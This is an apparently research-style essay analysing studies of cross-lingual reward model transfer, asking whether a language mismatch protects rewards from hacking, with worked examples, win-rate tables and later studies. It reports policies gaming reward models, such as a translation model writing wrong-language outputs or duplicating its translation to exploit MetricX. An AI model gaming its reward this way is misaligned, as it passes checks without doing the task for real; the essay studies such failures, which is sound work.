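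The human judgements support the paper's main claim, that a policy aligned with a foreign reward model is better than an unaligned one. The evidence that a foreign reward model can do better than a native one comes mostly from the language model judges.

### How a mismatch could protect the reward

Suppose a policy has written two Spanish summaries of a news story about a flood. Summary A is accurate and 40 words long. Summary B is 70 words long, leaves out the number of deaths and contains the word *además* ("moreover"). The true quality is 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, and the policy's summaries have an average quality of 1.0.

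A Spanish reward model measures quality correctly, except that it adds one point for *además*, because good summaries in its training data happened to contain that word. An English reward model does the same for "moreover". Neither summary contains "moreover", so the English reward model scores the better summary higher, while the Spanish one scores the worse summary higher. The last two rows of the table replace the word bonus with a length bonus of 0.02 points per word, and both reward models then score the worse summary higher.

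| Reward model | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Spanish, with a bonus for *además* | 2.0 | 2.5 | B |
| English, with a bonus for "moreover" | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Spanish, with a preference for length | 2.8 | 2.9 | B |
| English, with a preference for length | 2.8 | 2.9 | B |

The second row assumes that the bonus for "moreover" does not extend to *además*. If more than half of it carries over to the Spanish word, the English reward model also picks B.

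The effect of a quirk in the reward also depends on how often the policy produces the rewarded word. Suppose a tenth of its Spanish summaries contain *además* and one in 10,000 contains "moreover". A set of 64 samples then has a 99.9% chance of including at least one with *además*, but only a 0.6% chance of including one with "moreover". Best-of-$n$ can only choose among the policy's samples, so the English quirk rarely affects the choice.

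Under PPO the protection is less secure, because the policy can learn to write new things. With 1,000 policy steps and 32 responses per step, training covers about 32,000 responses. *Además* would appear in some 3,200 of them and "moreover" in about three, so the policy would have little chance to learn that the English word raises the reward. But the training objective still favours that word, because its ideal solution multiplies the odds of using a word with a one-point bonus by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. That would raise "moreover" from one Spanish summary in 10,000 to about 69% of them. A mismatch therefore delays this kind of hacking for a time that depends on how thoroughly the policy explores.

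Wu and colleagues compared their dialogue reward models with a rule that judges responses by length alone. The reward models agreed with the rule on 72.6% of validation items, whereas two unrelated models of the same accuracy would have agreed on 56.6%. Some of this agreement may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better, but changing the language would not remove any that comes from a bias towards padding.

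### When the evaluator grades its own choice

Wu and colleagues give several pieces of evidence for their explanation. One is that foreign reward models beat native ones much less often when the target-language reward model evaluates the responses than when PaLM-2-L or GPT-4 does. They reason that the target-language evaluator shares the native reward model's quirks and so overrates responses that exploit them.

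There is a simpler explanation for best-of-$n$. The paper calls the evaluator just "the target-language RM" and mentions no second copy, so it appears to be the same model that made the native selections. Write $r_T$ for its score, $y_T$ for the response it chose and $y_S$ for the response that a foreign reward model chose from the same 64. Then

$$r_T(x, y_T) \;\ge\; r_T(x, y_S)$$

for every prompt, because $y_T$ is by definition the response with the highest $r_T$. A foreign reward model could never win under this evaluator, whatever flaws either model had. If the two selections used separate sets of samples, the same would hold on average.

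A calculation shows how large the effect can be even when the reward models have no shortcuts to exploit. It assumes that each reward model's score is true quality plus its own random error, and that quality and both errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance. The response that either reward model selects from 64 then has a true quality about 1.7 standard deviations above average. On that scale, the native reward model gives its own choice an average score of 3.3 and the foreign reward model's choice 1.7, although the two are equally good on average.

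For PPO the inequality is not guaranteed, because training does not find the highest-scoring policy. But the native policy still has a large advantage, because it was trained on the same score that the evaluator assigns. A separate copy of the native reward model would be a fairer evaluator, though probably not a neutral one, given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about reward models with shared pretraining or preference data. Wu and colleagues' hypothesis predicts the pattern they report, but the pattern would also appear if the hypothesis were false.

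### The comparison with translated ratings

Translate-train offers a better test in principle. An English reward model and a Spanish one trained on the same ratings in translation should learn much the same things. If *además* replaced "moreover" in the translated data, the Spanish model would reward *además*, and a Spanish policy could exploit that. The protection view therefore predicts that using the English reward model directly will give better results than using the Spanish one.

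Across the 30 foreign pairings in best-of-64 summarisation, direct transfer had an average win rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.5% for translate-train, with PaLM-2-L as the judge. Wu and colleagues call this weak evidence that a language mismatch protects the reward, since errors by Google Translate could also explain the difference.

Most of the gap comes from English ratings, for which direct transfer averaged 64.7% and translate-train 58.7%. Across the other source languages, the averages were 57.6% and 57.2%. Turkish ratings also worked better untranslated, by 2.6 points, but Russian ratings worked better translated, by 2.2 points. A word-level shortcut should cause trouble in translation whatever language it came from, so the protection view does not explain why English ratings worked so much better untranslated while Russian ratings worked worse. English may differ because it was the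 most common of the six languages in mT5's pretraining text, which could have helped the reward model learn more from ratings in English than from the same ratings in another language.

The translated reward models allow another comparison, which the paper does not make. They score text in the policy's own language, so no mismatch protects them, yet 12 of the 30 beat the native reward model. Ten of these were for the Russian and Turkish policies, where every translated reward model beat the native one. A foreign reward model beat the native one in 17 pairings, and in ten of these the translated reward model trained on the same ratings also beat it. In those ten cases, something other than a language mismatch, such as better or more plentiful ratings, was probably enough to produce the gain. The other seven, for German, Spanish and Vietnamese policies, could still be explained by protection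 from the mismatch or by translation errors.

As further support, Wu and colleagues report that word counts predict reward models' scores slightly better when the models work in their own language.

### An unusual result for Vietnamese

The paper does not discuss the pattern that best fits the protection view. Under PPO, both PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 ranked the Vietnamese reward model first for the German, English, Spanish, Russian and Turkish policies. For the Vietnamese policy, PaLM-2-L ranked it fourth and GPT-4 third. General quality cannot easily explain this, because a reward model good enough to come first in five other languages should also do well in the language of its own ratings. A reward model with Vietnamese shortcuts that only the Vietnamese policy could use would produce this ranking.

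However, this is a single case, found only by looking through all the results. The other five reward models show no comparable drop in their own language. The Vietnamese one doesn't either under best-of-64, where PaLM-2-L ranked it fourth or lower for every policy. Several of the PPO leads are also small. For the Turkish policy, PaLM-2-L put the Vietnamese reward model only 0.1 points ahead of the next best.

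### Protection from what?

The main objection to the protection view is that there may have been no decline in quality for a language mismatch to prevent. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues plotted win rates against KL divergence for the summarisation policies, saw no clear correlation and concluded that they did not observe over-optimisation.

The policies stayed close to their starting points, with a KL divergence of 0.01 to 4.37 nats under PPO, depending on the pairing, and at most 3.17 nats for best-of-64. Since reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, even 4.37 nats may be well short of the peak. The Russian policy moved by at most 0.15 nats with any reward model, so its PPO results are almost no evidence of which reward model is easier to hack. Yet it accounts for four of the 16 PPO pairings in which PaLM-2-L put the foreign reward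 model ahead.

The plot also cannot rule out over-optimisation, because it shows only where each PPO run ended. The runs have different reward models and target languages, so their curves differ. If some had passed their peak and others had not, the combined plot could easily show no correlation.

The Vietnamese policy trained with its native reward model moved furthest of all, so it is the best candidate for over-optimisation. PaLM-2-L gave it a win rate of 53.6%, compared with 59.3% for the Vietnamese policy trained with the German reward model, which moved less than half as far. But GPT-4 rated the two almost equally, at 61.6% and 62.4%. Averaged over all languages, native reward models moved the policies by 1.58 nats and foreign ones by 1.35. The larger movement could mean that policies were exploiting their native reward models or that they were getting a clearer signal from them.

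A weaker version of the hypothesis remains, and it does not require over-optimisation. In the example of the flood, the starting policy's average quality was 1.0. The Spanish reward model chose a summary with a quality of 1.5, and the English one chose a summary with a quality of 2.0. An experimenter would see the gold reward rise in both cases, but because of the shortcut, the Spanish reward model achieved only half of the possible gain. This is reward hacking without over-optimisation. It could explain why a native reward model gave a smaller improvement at a short distance, but a reward model with more random error would give the same result. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would need to identify the words that the native reward model overrates and check whether the native policy uses them more often. Wu and colleagues did not report such a check.

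If the shortcuts are real, the difference between native and foreign reward models should grow with further optimisation, as the native policy makes more use of them. The experiments cannot test this, because best-of-$n$ results are available only for $n = 64$ and PPO win rates only for the end of training.

### Newer models

These experiments used models that are now old, and no one appears to have published a replication of the comparison on 2025 or 2026 models. The nearest follow-up, *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2025), finds that English reward models score 3 to 4% higher than native ones on a multilingual benchmark. That benchmark measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses, so the result does not show which reward model would be easier for a policy to hack. The cross-lingual test in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*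 (2025) has the same limitation, because it measures how accurately reward models trained on English comparisons rank machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese.

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train nine models in 11 languages. The reward came mainly from checking whether an answer was correct and included no learned preference for particular words. Training in a language usually gave the best results in that language. This is at least consistent with the idea that native training loses its advantage only when the reward has flaws, although the study varied the language of the problems, not the language of a reward model.

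*Best-of-L* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to choose among mathematical answers in several languages, which worked better than choosing among answers in one language. The extra languages supply a wider range of answers, which is a different benefit from protection against hacking. *CroCo* (2026) tests a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on responses in 23 languages besides English, but it uses the same model for every language, so there is no comparison with a native reward model.

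Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, combined foreign and native ratings. They trained reward models on other languages so that the models could adapt to a new one in a few further training steps, then adapted them with as few as 100 comparisons in the target language. With that little data, their methods raised win rates by up to 33.4% over standard methods. This makes foreign ratings more useful, but it does not show whether the adapted reward models have fewer shortcuts than native ones.

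*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) considers translating each response into English before scoring it with an English-trained reward, which would remove any protection from the language mismatch. The translation is meant to keep the text within the range that the reward, an implicit one derived from DPO, handles well. In the flood example, the translator would turn *además* into "moreover", and an English reward with the matching quirk would then choose the worse summary. Scoring the same Spanish responses with and without translation would therefore help to test the protection view, if the experimenter could separate the effect of the shortcut from that of translation errors. The method also subtracts a length penalty to counter a bias that could affect the reward in either language.

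## The view that reward-model quality explains the gain

On the quality view, a foreign reward model that gives better results than the native one is just a better reward model, perhaps because it learned from more ratings or more careful raters. It should then also do well in other languages.

One can write this as a formula for the win rate $w_{s,t}$ of a policy in target language $t$ aligned with a reward model from source language $s$:

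$$w_{s,t} = \mu + a_s + b_t + c\,[s=t] + \varepsilon_{s,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is the quality of the reward model, $b_t$ is how readily the policy improves, and $\varepsilon_{s,t}$ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when the languages match and 0 when they differ, so $c$ is the effect of a match. Under the quality view, $c$ should be zero. It is negative if a mismatch protects the reward and positive if a mismatch weakens the reward.

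### Giving every reward model equal weight

The number of times foreign reward models beat native ones reflects both $c$ and differences in quality. Wu and colleagues tested every reward model on every policy, which makes it possible to separate the two. In their summarisation results, each source language and each target language appears once among the six same-language pairings and five times among the 30 different-language ones. Each therefore has a weight of one sixth in the average for each group, so $a_s$ and $b_t$ cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, and the difference estimates $c$.

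The paper does not report these averages, but they can be calculated from its published win rates. For best-of-64 with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the six same-language win rates add up to 352.2, an average of 58.7%. All 36 win rates add up to 2,116.5, which leaves 1,764.3 for the 30 different-language pairings, an average of 58.8%. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

| Task and method | Judge | Same language | Different language |
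|---|---|---:|---:|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | PaLM-2-L | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Summaries, best-of-64 | GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Summaries, PPO | GPT-4 | 59.0 | 58.4 |
| Dialogue, best-of-64 | PaLM-2-L | 59.3 | 58.2 |
| Dialogue, best-of-64 | GPT-4 | 52.9 | 54.2 |

The scatter around the fitted formula gives a rough margin of error. For summaries, the 95% interval around each difference is about ±1.1 points for best-of-64 and ±1.3 for PPO. Matching the languages therefore probably changed the best-of-64 win rate by less than 1.3 points in either direction. Dialogue has only nine pairings, and the two judges disagree about which average is higher.

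Human judgements cover a smaller version of the comparison, with English and Spanish reward models on English and Spanish policies. The two averages differ by at most 0.3 points for best-of-64 summaries, PPO summaries and best-of-64 dialogue, but the human samples are so small that they could miss a real difference of several points.

The quality of the reward models explains much more. For any one policy, win rates vary with the reward model used. In best-of-64 summarisation, the reward models' overall average win rates account for 86% of this variation with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 90% with GPT-4. Under PPO, the figure is 61%. With PaLM-2-L, the English reward model has the highest overall average and the Russian one the lowest, which explains why no foreign reward model beat the native one for the English policy, while all five did for the Russian policy.

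The Turkish reward model is the clearest exception. Its overall average implies a win rate of 63.0% for the Turkish policy, but the win rate was only 60.4% when PaLM-2-L was the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same pairing had a win rate of 66.6%, close to the 66.4% that the averages imply, which makes it less likely that a Turkish shortcut caused the shortfall.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model on English and German ratings together. If the German ratings had introduced shortcuts that a German policy could exploit, this combined reward model should have given that policy a lower win rate than the English reward model did. The win rate was 56.6% with the combined reward model, 56.4% with the English one and 52.3% with the German one. Adding the German ratings therefore did not visibly lower the win rate, although the English ratings may have diluted any German shortcuts.

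### The best of five foreign reward models

A developer who tries five foreign reward models and one native one has five chances to find a good foreign one. Suppose all six are equally good and each measured win rate differs from the true value only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$. The native result is right on average. The best of the five foreign results is too high, and beats the native one by an average of

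$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 5z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^4\,dz \approx 1.16\,s,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The scatter in the best-of-64 summarisation results is about 1.2 points, which would give a lead of 1.4 points. A foreign reward model would also come first for five policies out of six.

With PaLM-2-L as the judge, a foreign reward model came first for five of the six policies, and the best foreign one beat the native one by 4.0 points on average. This lead is larger than 1.4 points because the reward models are not equally good. A fairer benchmark is to treat each of the six reward models in turn as the native one and compare it with the best of the other five. Averaged over all the policies, that lead is 3.9 points, so the native reward models did about as well against the best alternative as a randomly chosen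 reward model would have.

Foreign reward models sometimes gave better results, which is all that Wu and colleagues claim, but the same pattern would appear if language had no effect. A developer can still use the result to choose a reward model, preferably checking the choice on fresh prompts.

### The missing benefit of accuracy

An average difference near zero could also hide two effects that cancel out. Native reward models predicted held-out ratings more accurately than foreign ones, but this didn't lead to higher win rates. Their average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.7% for foreign models, a difference of 3.5 points with an interval of about ±1.8 by the same method. The native reward model was the most accurate of the six in every language except Russian, where it was the least accurate.

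Shortcuts could explain the loss. A reward model that gives a bonus for *además* predicts held-out ratings more accurately if good summaries there also tend to contain the word, but the bonus becomes a poor guide to quality once the reward model selects among a policy's samples. The native reward model would then gain from its better knowledge of Spanish and lose about as much through reward hacking.

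This kind of accuracy may also matter little for alignment. Raters label each summary good or bad, so accuracy depends on whether a score falls on the right side of a cut-off. Suppose they label Spanish summary A good and summary B bad. The Spanish reward model gives A a 60% chance of being good and B 40%, so it classifies both correctly. The English reward model scores all Spanish text lower, giving A 45% and B 25%. It classifies both as bad, so its accuracy is half as high, but it still ranks A above B. Best-of-$n$ would therefore choose A over B with either reward model.

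A native reward model can also learn the habits of the raters in its language. For example, the majority verdict accounts for 52.9% of the German ratings but 67.9% of the Vietnamese ones. Learning these habits helps the model predict other ratings from the same dataset, but may not help it identify the summary that another judge would prefer.

Wu and colleagues ranked the reward models by accuracy and by win rate for each target language, then compared the two rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.1. Taking the reward models two at a time gives 90 pairs across the six policies. For best-of-64 with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the more accurate reward model had the higher win rate in 49 pairs and the lower win rate in 40, and the remaining pair tied in accuracy.

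Accuracy predicted win rate just as poorly among foreign reward models alone, where the more accurate one had the higher win rate in 31 of 60 pairs. Native shortcuts cannot explain this, because neither reward model in these pairs is native. The English reward model was the least accurate of the six on German ratings, at 62.2%, but gave the German policy its highest win rate. The lack of visible benefit from 3.5 extra points of accuracy is therefore unsurprising and can be explained without hacking, though shortcuts may still have played some part.

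The low correlation is also a problem for the quality view because it leaves no independent measure of quality. Gao and colleagues had suspected that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, but these results give little reason to expect that across languages. Wu and colleagues did not find a good substitute for accuracy either. The ranking of source languages by win rate did not follow the amount of preference data or pretraining text. They also tested 123 features of grammar and sound structure to see whether a reward model works better on a language that shares a feature with its own. Only four features passed an uncorrected 5% test, fewer than the roughly six expected by chance.

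"Better reward model" could then mean little more than "the one with higher win rates". The view still makes the testable prediction that a reward model which does well for one policy will do well for others. This prediction largely held in best-of-64 summarisation.

### The same comparisons in five languages

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues removed the differences between raters that complicate Wu and colleagues' results by using the same comparisons for every language. They collected about 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained reward models on each version, starting from two multilingual models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

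To test the reward models, they translated RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. "Native" means trained on translations into the test language. The last two columns come from an appendix that uses a larger Qwen model.

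| Test language | Llama 3B, native | Llama 3B, English | Qwen 3B, native | Qwen 3B, English | Qwen 7B, native | Qwen 7B, English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.7 |

With the 3B models, the English reward model beat the native one in every language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. With the 7B model, the English reward model ranged from 0.9 points behind the native one to 1.1 points ahead. A larger model may be better at learning from imperfect translations.

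The design puts the native reward models at a disadvantage. The English model learned from the original text, while the others learned from translations that may contain errors or blur the difference between two responses. Most of the pairs also came from a dataset labelled by another reward model, ArmoRM, and no one checked whether the labels still held after translation. The results show that the English data were more useful than translations of them, at least for small models, but not how an English reward model would compare with one trained on judgements by Spanish speakers.

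Leaving out the English reward model makes the comparison fairer, because the other four learned from translations. With the Llama model, those four averaged 70.2% accuracy in their own language and 70.5% in the other three. The figures were 72.3% and 72.9% for the smaller Qwen model, and 75.6% and 75.2% for the larger one. So matching the reward model's language to the test language made almost no difference even to accuracy.

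This contrasts with the 3.5-point advantage of native reward models in Wu and colleagues' data. Those models could have gained that advantage by learning the habits of local raters, which would not help here because all the labels have the same origin. Shortcuts could also explain the contrast. RewardBench and the training pairs come from different sources, so a word associated with good ratings in training may not predict the right answer in the benchmark.

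Chinese chat is also a large exception to the pattern in the overall averages. The English reward model scored 54.7% there against the native one's 68.7% with Llama, and 58.7% against 69.8% with the smaller Qwen model. It made up for this with leads of 26.7 and 16.9 points in reasoning, which includes mathematics and programming. Without the reasoning category, the native reward model would be ahead in Chinese by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen.

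A language mismatch alone does not explain the weakness in Chinese chat. With the smaller Qwen model, the reward models trained on Spanish, Italian and Korean translations scored between 68.7% and 70.1%, about the same as the native reward model. The English reward model may have been at a disadvantage because the benchmark is machine-translated and it was the only one not trained on machine-translated text.

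Hong and colleagues offer another explanation for the lead of the English reward models, which is that English training does less damage to what the base model already knows. They took passages that exist in all five languages and recorded the network's final internal representation of each version, a long list of numbers. Stacking the five lists gives a matrix with five rows, whose singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_5$ measure how much it varies in different directions. The researchers calculated

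$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}.$$

$f$ is 1 if the network represents all five versions identically, and 0.2 if the five vectors are equal in length and at right angles to one another. English reward models stayed closest to the base model on this measure, while Korean ones moved furthest towards 1, especially with Llama. Hong and colleagues call this shift representation collapse and argue that it harms generalisation.

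The evidence for this is a correlation across only a few reward models, and poor translations could have caused both the collapse and the lower accuracy. It is also unclear how much collapse is harmful. Cross-lingual transfer depends on the network representing a text and its translation in similar ways, which would also raise $f$. The measure cannot distinguish a network that ignores the language of a passage from one that has lost information about the passage's content.

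The study also used the reward models for alignment. The researchers translated 10,000 prompts into each language, sampled four responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the highest- and lowest-reward responses as a preference pair for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' answers with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo. Averaged over five training runs, labels from the English reward model raised the win rate most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. They beat native labels in Spanish, Italian and Korean and tied with them in Chinese, where the English reward model was weak at chat. The study reports quality only after training, so it cannot show whether over-optimisation occurred.

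### English prompts for foreign responses

The quality of a reward can also depend on how developers use it. Yang, Wu and colleagues used the implicit reward of an English-trained DPO model to score responses in Spanish, Russian, German and French in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*. They tried giving the model the prompt in the language of the response, and also tried an English version of the prompt with an added instruction to answer in that language. In both cases the reward for response $y$ is

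$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ sets the length penalty. Only the language of the prompt $x$ changes. As a third option, they translated the response into English and scored it with the English prompt.

To check the scores, they had GPT-4o compare 100 pairs of responses in each language. Averaged over the four languages, the reward agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of pairs when prompts were in the target language and 65% when they were in English. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on multilingual preferences agreed on 62%. With translated responses, agreement was 47%, no better than chance, so a translation-based test for shortcuts would need much better translations.

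The comparison between the two prompts used the same response language and the same English-trained model to supply the reward, so the nine-point gain is hard to attribute to a change in how well the two matched. English prompts probably kept the model closer to what it had learned.

However, the pairs may favour the English-prompt method, since each pair consists of the responses that method scored highest and lowest out of ten. The paper doesn't mention separate pairs for the other methods. If all the methods were tested on the same pairs, the others were tested on pairs selected for a wide gap in English-prompt scores. This is another selection effect, and it could account for some of the lead.

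Yang and colleagues then used the scores to train the policy further. Two rounds raised the average win rate across English and the four other languages by 12.7%, but only by 6.0% after a correction for length. Longer answers may therefore account for about half of the apparent improvement, despite the length penalty.

### A reward that does not depend on language

The multilingual reinforcement learning study by Dobler and colleagues is a useful comparison because its main reward, an automatic check of the final answer, should work equally well in every language. A correct answer earns one point, the right format adds half a point, and reasoning in the required language adds another half. Differences between the training languages therefore cannot come from uneven quality in human ratings.

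In the transfer results, the policies had to reason in English whatever the language of the problem. On the types of task used in training, practice in one language raised scores by 28.1 points in that language and by about 21.9 in the others, averaged over nine models and 11 training languages. These averages again give every training language equal weight. Transfer was strong, but training in the target language was clearly better. Training in Swahili raised Swahili scores by 32.2 points, while training in Telugu, the next best language, raised them by 20.5.

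English was not the best foreign training language for any of the other ten languages. Spanish, for example, was the best for German, French, Russian and Thai. If English were a better source for every kind of training, it should have done well here too. Its lead in the reward-model experiments more likely comes from the English preference data, or from some feature of reward modelling that this study does not cover.

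Dobler and colleagues also compared target-language training with training in the best foreign language, chosen separately for each test language after seeing the results. This favours foreign-language training even more than picking the best of five reward models does, because there are ten candidates. Target-language training still did better for most models and languages. Wu and colleagues' results show no sign of an own-language advantage, although one this large would be easy to see.

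The advantage in Dobler and colleagues' study comes from training in the target language, so its size does not show how much a native reward model should help. The advantage also depended on the task, as the target language was no longer consistently the best one to train in for types of problem that were not part of the training.

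## The view that a language mismatch weakens the reward

A reward model trained only on English ratings has no Spanish ratings to correct its mistakes about Spanish text. Those mistakes may matter little for ordinary summaries, but optimisation favours whatever scores highest, including odd responses unlike anything the raters saw.

If a language mismatch weakens the reward, then $c$, the language-matching effect in the win-rate formula, should be positive and grow as optimisation continues. Supporting evidence comes from benchmarks, where reward models make more errors outside English, and from training runs in which multilingual rewards failed badly.

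### Accuracy outside English

The usual test is M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into 23 languages. *mR3* reports scores on both benchmarks for many judges, including three versions of each of three Qwen3 models. One version had no training as a judge, one (R3) was trained to judge on English data, and one (mR3) was trained on data in 72 languages. For these scores, the judges wrote out their reasoning in English before giving a verdict.

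| Model | Training as a judge | RewardBench, English | M-RewardBench | Gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 88.0 | 84.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | 87.5 | 84.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 languages | 89.7 | 87.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 88.8 | 86.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 88.8 | 85.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 languages | 90.5 | 88.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 89.7 | 88.5 | 1.3 |
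| Qwen3-14B | English | 91.0 | 88.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 1.6 |

Every judge in the table is less accurate on the translated comparisons in M-RewardBench than on the English ones. The 14B judge trained on English data chose the wrong response in 9.0% of the English comparisons and 11.9% of the translated ones, about a third more often. English training raised this model's accuracy by 1.3 points in English and lowered it by 0.4 points on M-RewardBench. The same training didn't improve the 8B model's accuracy in English and lowered it by 0.7 points on M-RewardBench.

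Training in 72 languages improved both scores at every size, but the mR3 judges also had 100,000 training examples, compared with 4,000 to 14,000 for R3. At 14B, the extra examples did not help in English, where R3 was still 0.2 points ahead. The language of the data therefore probably explains some of mR3's 1.1-point lead on M-RewardBench.

These differences are small, although an average over 23 languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. A judge that does well on M-RewardBench can also score much lower than its rivals on another test. Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, a larger judge trained on 13 languages, comes within 0.2 points of the 14B mR3 judge on M-RewardBench, but on MM-Eval, which covers 18 languages, it scores 76.3% and the mR3 judge scores 86.1%. *mR3* then used each judge to train the same policy by DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained policies' answers with its own.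 Over 23 languages, the policy's win rate rose from 39.1% to 47.0% with Nemotron and to 45.2% with mR3, so the judge that did much worse on MM-Eval produced a slightly better policy.

In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically whether benchmark scores predict the results of alignment. They trained a Llama-based policy with each of 17 reward models and tested the policies on cultural knowledge and open-ended cultural questions. M-RewardBench accuracy explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on their own benchmark, CARB, explained more than 60%. CARB covers ten cultures, each in its own language, and the reward model has to pick the one culturally appropriate response out of four.

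CARB also gives some support to the weakening view. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model that outputs a single number, scores 77.5% in English and 64.3% in Vietnamese. Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, scores 71.5% and 78.4%. The Vietnamese questions may be harder or easier than the English ones, but that would not reverse the models' ranking. INF-ORM may depend more heavily on English ratings, or its underlying model may be worse at Vietnamese. Part of the contrast may come from the English questions, since Zhang and colleagues found that prompted judges had trouble with small differences between good responses to them.

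What a policy finds when it searches for high scores is a matter for training runs.

### A reward that accepted the wrong language

The most dramatic failure comes from machine translation. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve translation into languages for which few human translations exist, so they trained on monolingual text. A policy translated each sentence, and MetricX, a learned quality estimator, served as the reward model. It scored each translation against the source on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. MetricX is built on mT5, which was pretrained on 101 languages, so Liu and colleagues expected it to be reliable even for languages with little data.

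Training with MetricX as the only reward raised the share of outputs in the wrong language from 7.7% for the starting model, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, to 92.4%. For translation out of the main test languages, the average spBLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 15.7 to 1.5. Some of the wrong-language outputs were copies of the source sentence, and MetricX gives such copies a perfect score.

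MetricX gave high scores to some outputs in the wrong language. A model asked to translate an English sentence about drug-resistant tuberculosis into Spanish could earn −1.85 by writing Portuguese. An English paraphrase of a sentence about the founder of a doorbell company, which should have been translated into Chinese, earned −0.66. MetricX also gave high scores to translations with invented additions. A Chinese translation of a sentence about gymnastics earned −2.05 although it ended with a new remark about athletes not having to worry about safety.

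A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, exploited MetricX by writing its translation twice every time. MetricX can score a translation with or without a human reference, which it receives as extra text after the candidate, so it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models did not do this.

Poor knowledge of rare languages cannot explain all of these errors. MetricX made them with Spanish, German, Polish and Chinese as target languages, and the Portuguese sentence about tuberculosis is a good translation into the wrong language. Liu and colleagues describe the estimator as indifferent to language. The similar representations that make cross-lingual transfer possible may also cause this flaw, because a network that represents a sentence and its translation similarly tends to give them similar scores, even when one is in the wrong language.

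The policy could find this flaw quickly. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt (eight in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If 7.7% of translations are in the wrong language and these errors are spread evenly, a group of eight contains at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.077)^8 \approx 0.47.$$

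In practice the errors cluster in difficult language pairs, so fewer groups would contain an error. The policy would still sample this flaw far more often than a Spanish policy would sample the word "moreover".

### Repairing the translation reward

Liu and colleagues kept MetricX and added two checks. A language identifier tests whether the output is in the requested language, and if it is not, the translation gets −25, the lowest possible score. The other check matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation, using the internal representations of a multilingual network. If the source has $m$ words, the translation has $n$ and the method finds $a$ matching pairs, the word-alignment score is

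$$r_{\text{wa}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2a}{m+n}, \qquad P = \frac{a}{n}, \quad R = \frac{a}{m}.$$

Invented additions lower $P$, and omissions lower $R$. For example, a ten-word translation of a ten-word sentence with nine matches scores 0.90. If the policy adds an invented clause of eight words, the score falls to $18/28$, or 0.64. The complete reward for a translation in the right language is

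$$r = r_{\text{MetricX}} + 20\,r_{\text{wa}},$$

so the invented clause costs 5.1 points, which is more than MetricX would usually add for it.

The word check is also flawed, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Training on it led to translations with foreign words mixed in, which the language identifier often missed. Liu and colleagues therefore used another tool to find and remove these words before scoring.

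The next table gives the full method's average results for translation out of the main test languages. It includes scores from xCOMET, another learned evaluator, where any output in the wrong language is given the lowest score.

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, language check and word check | 18.1 | 70.3 |

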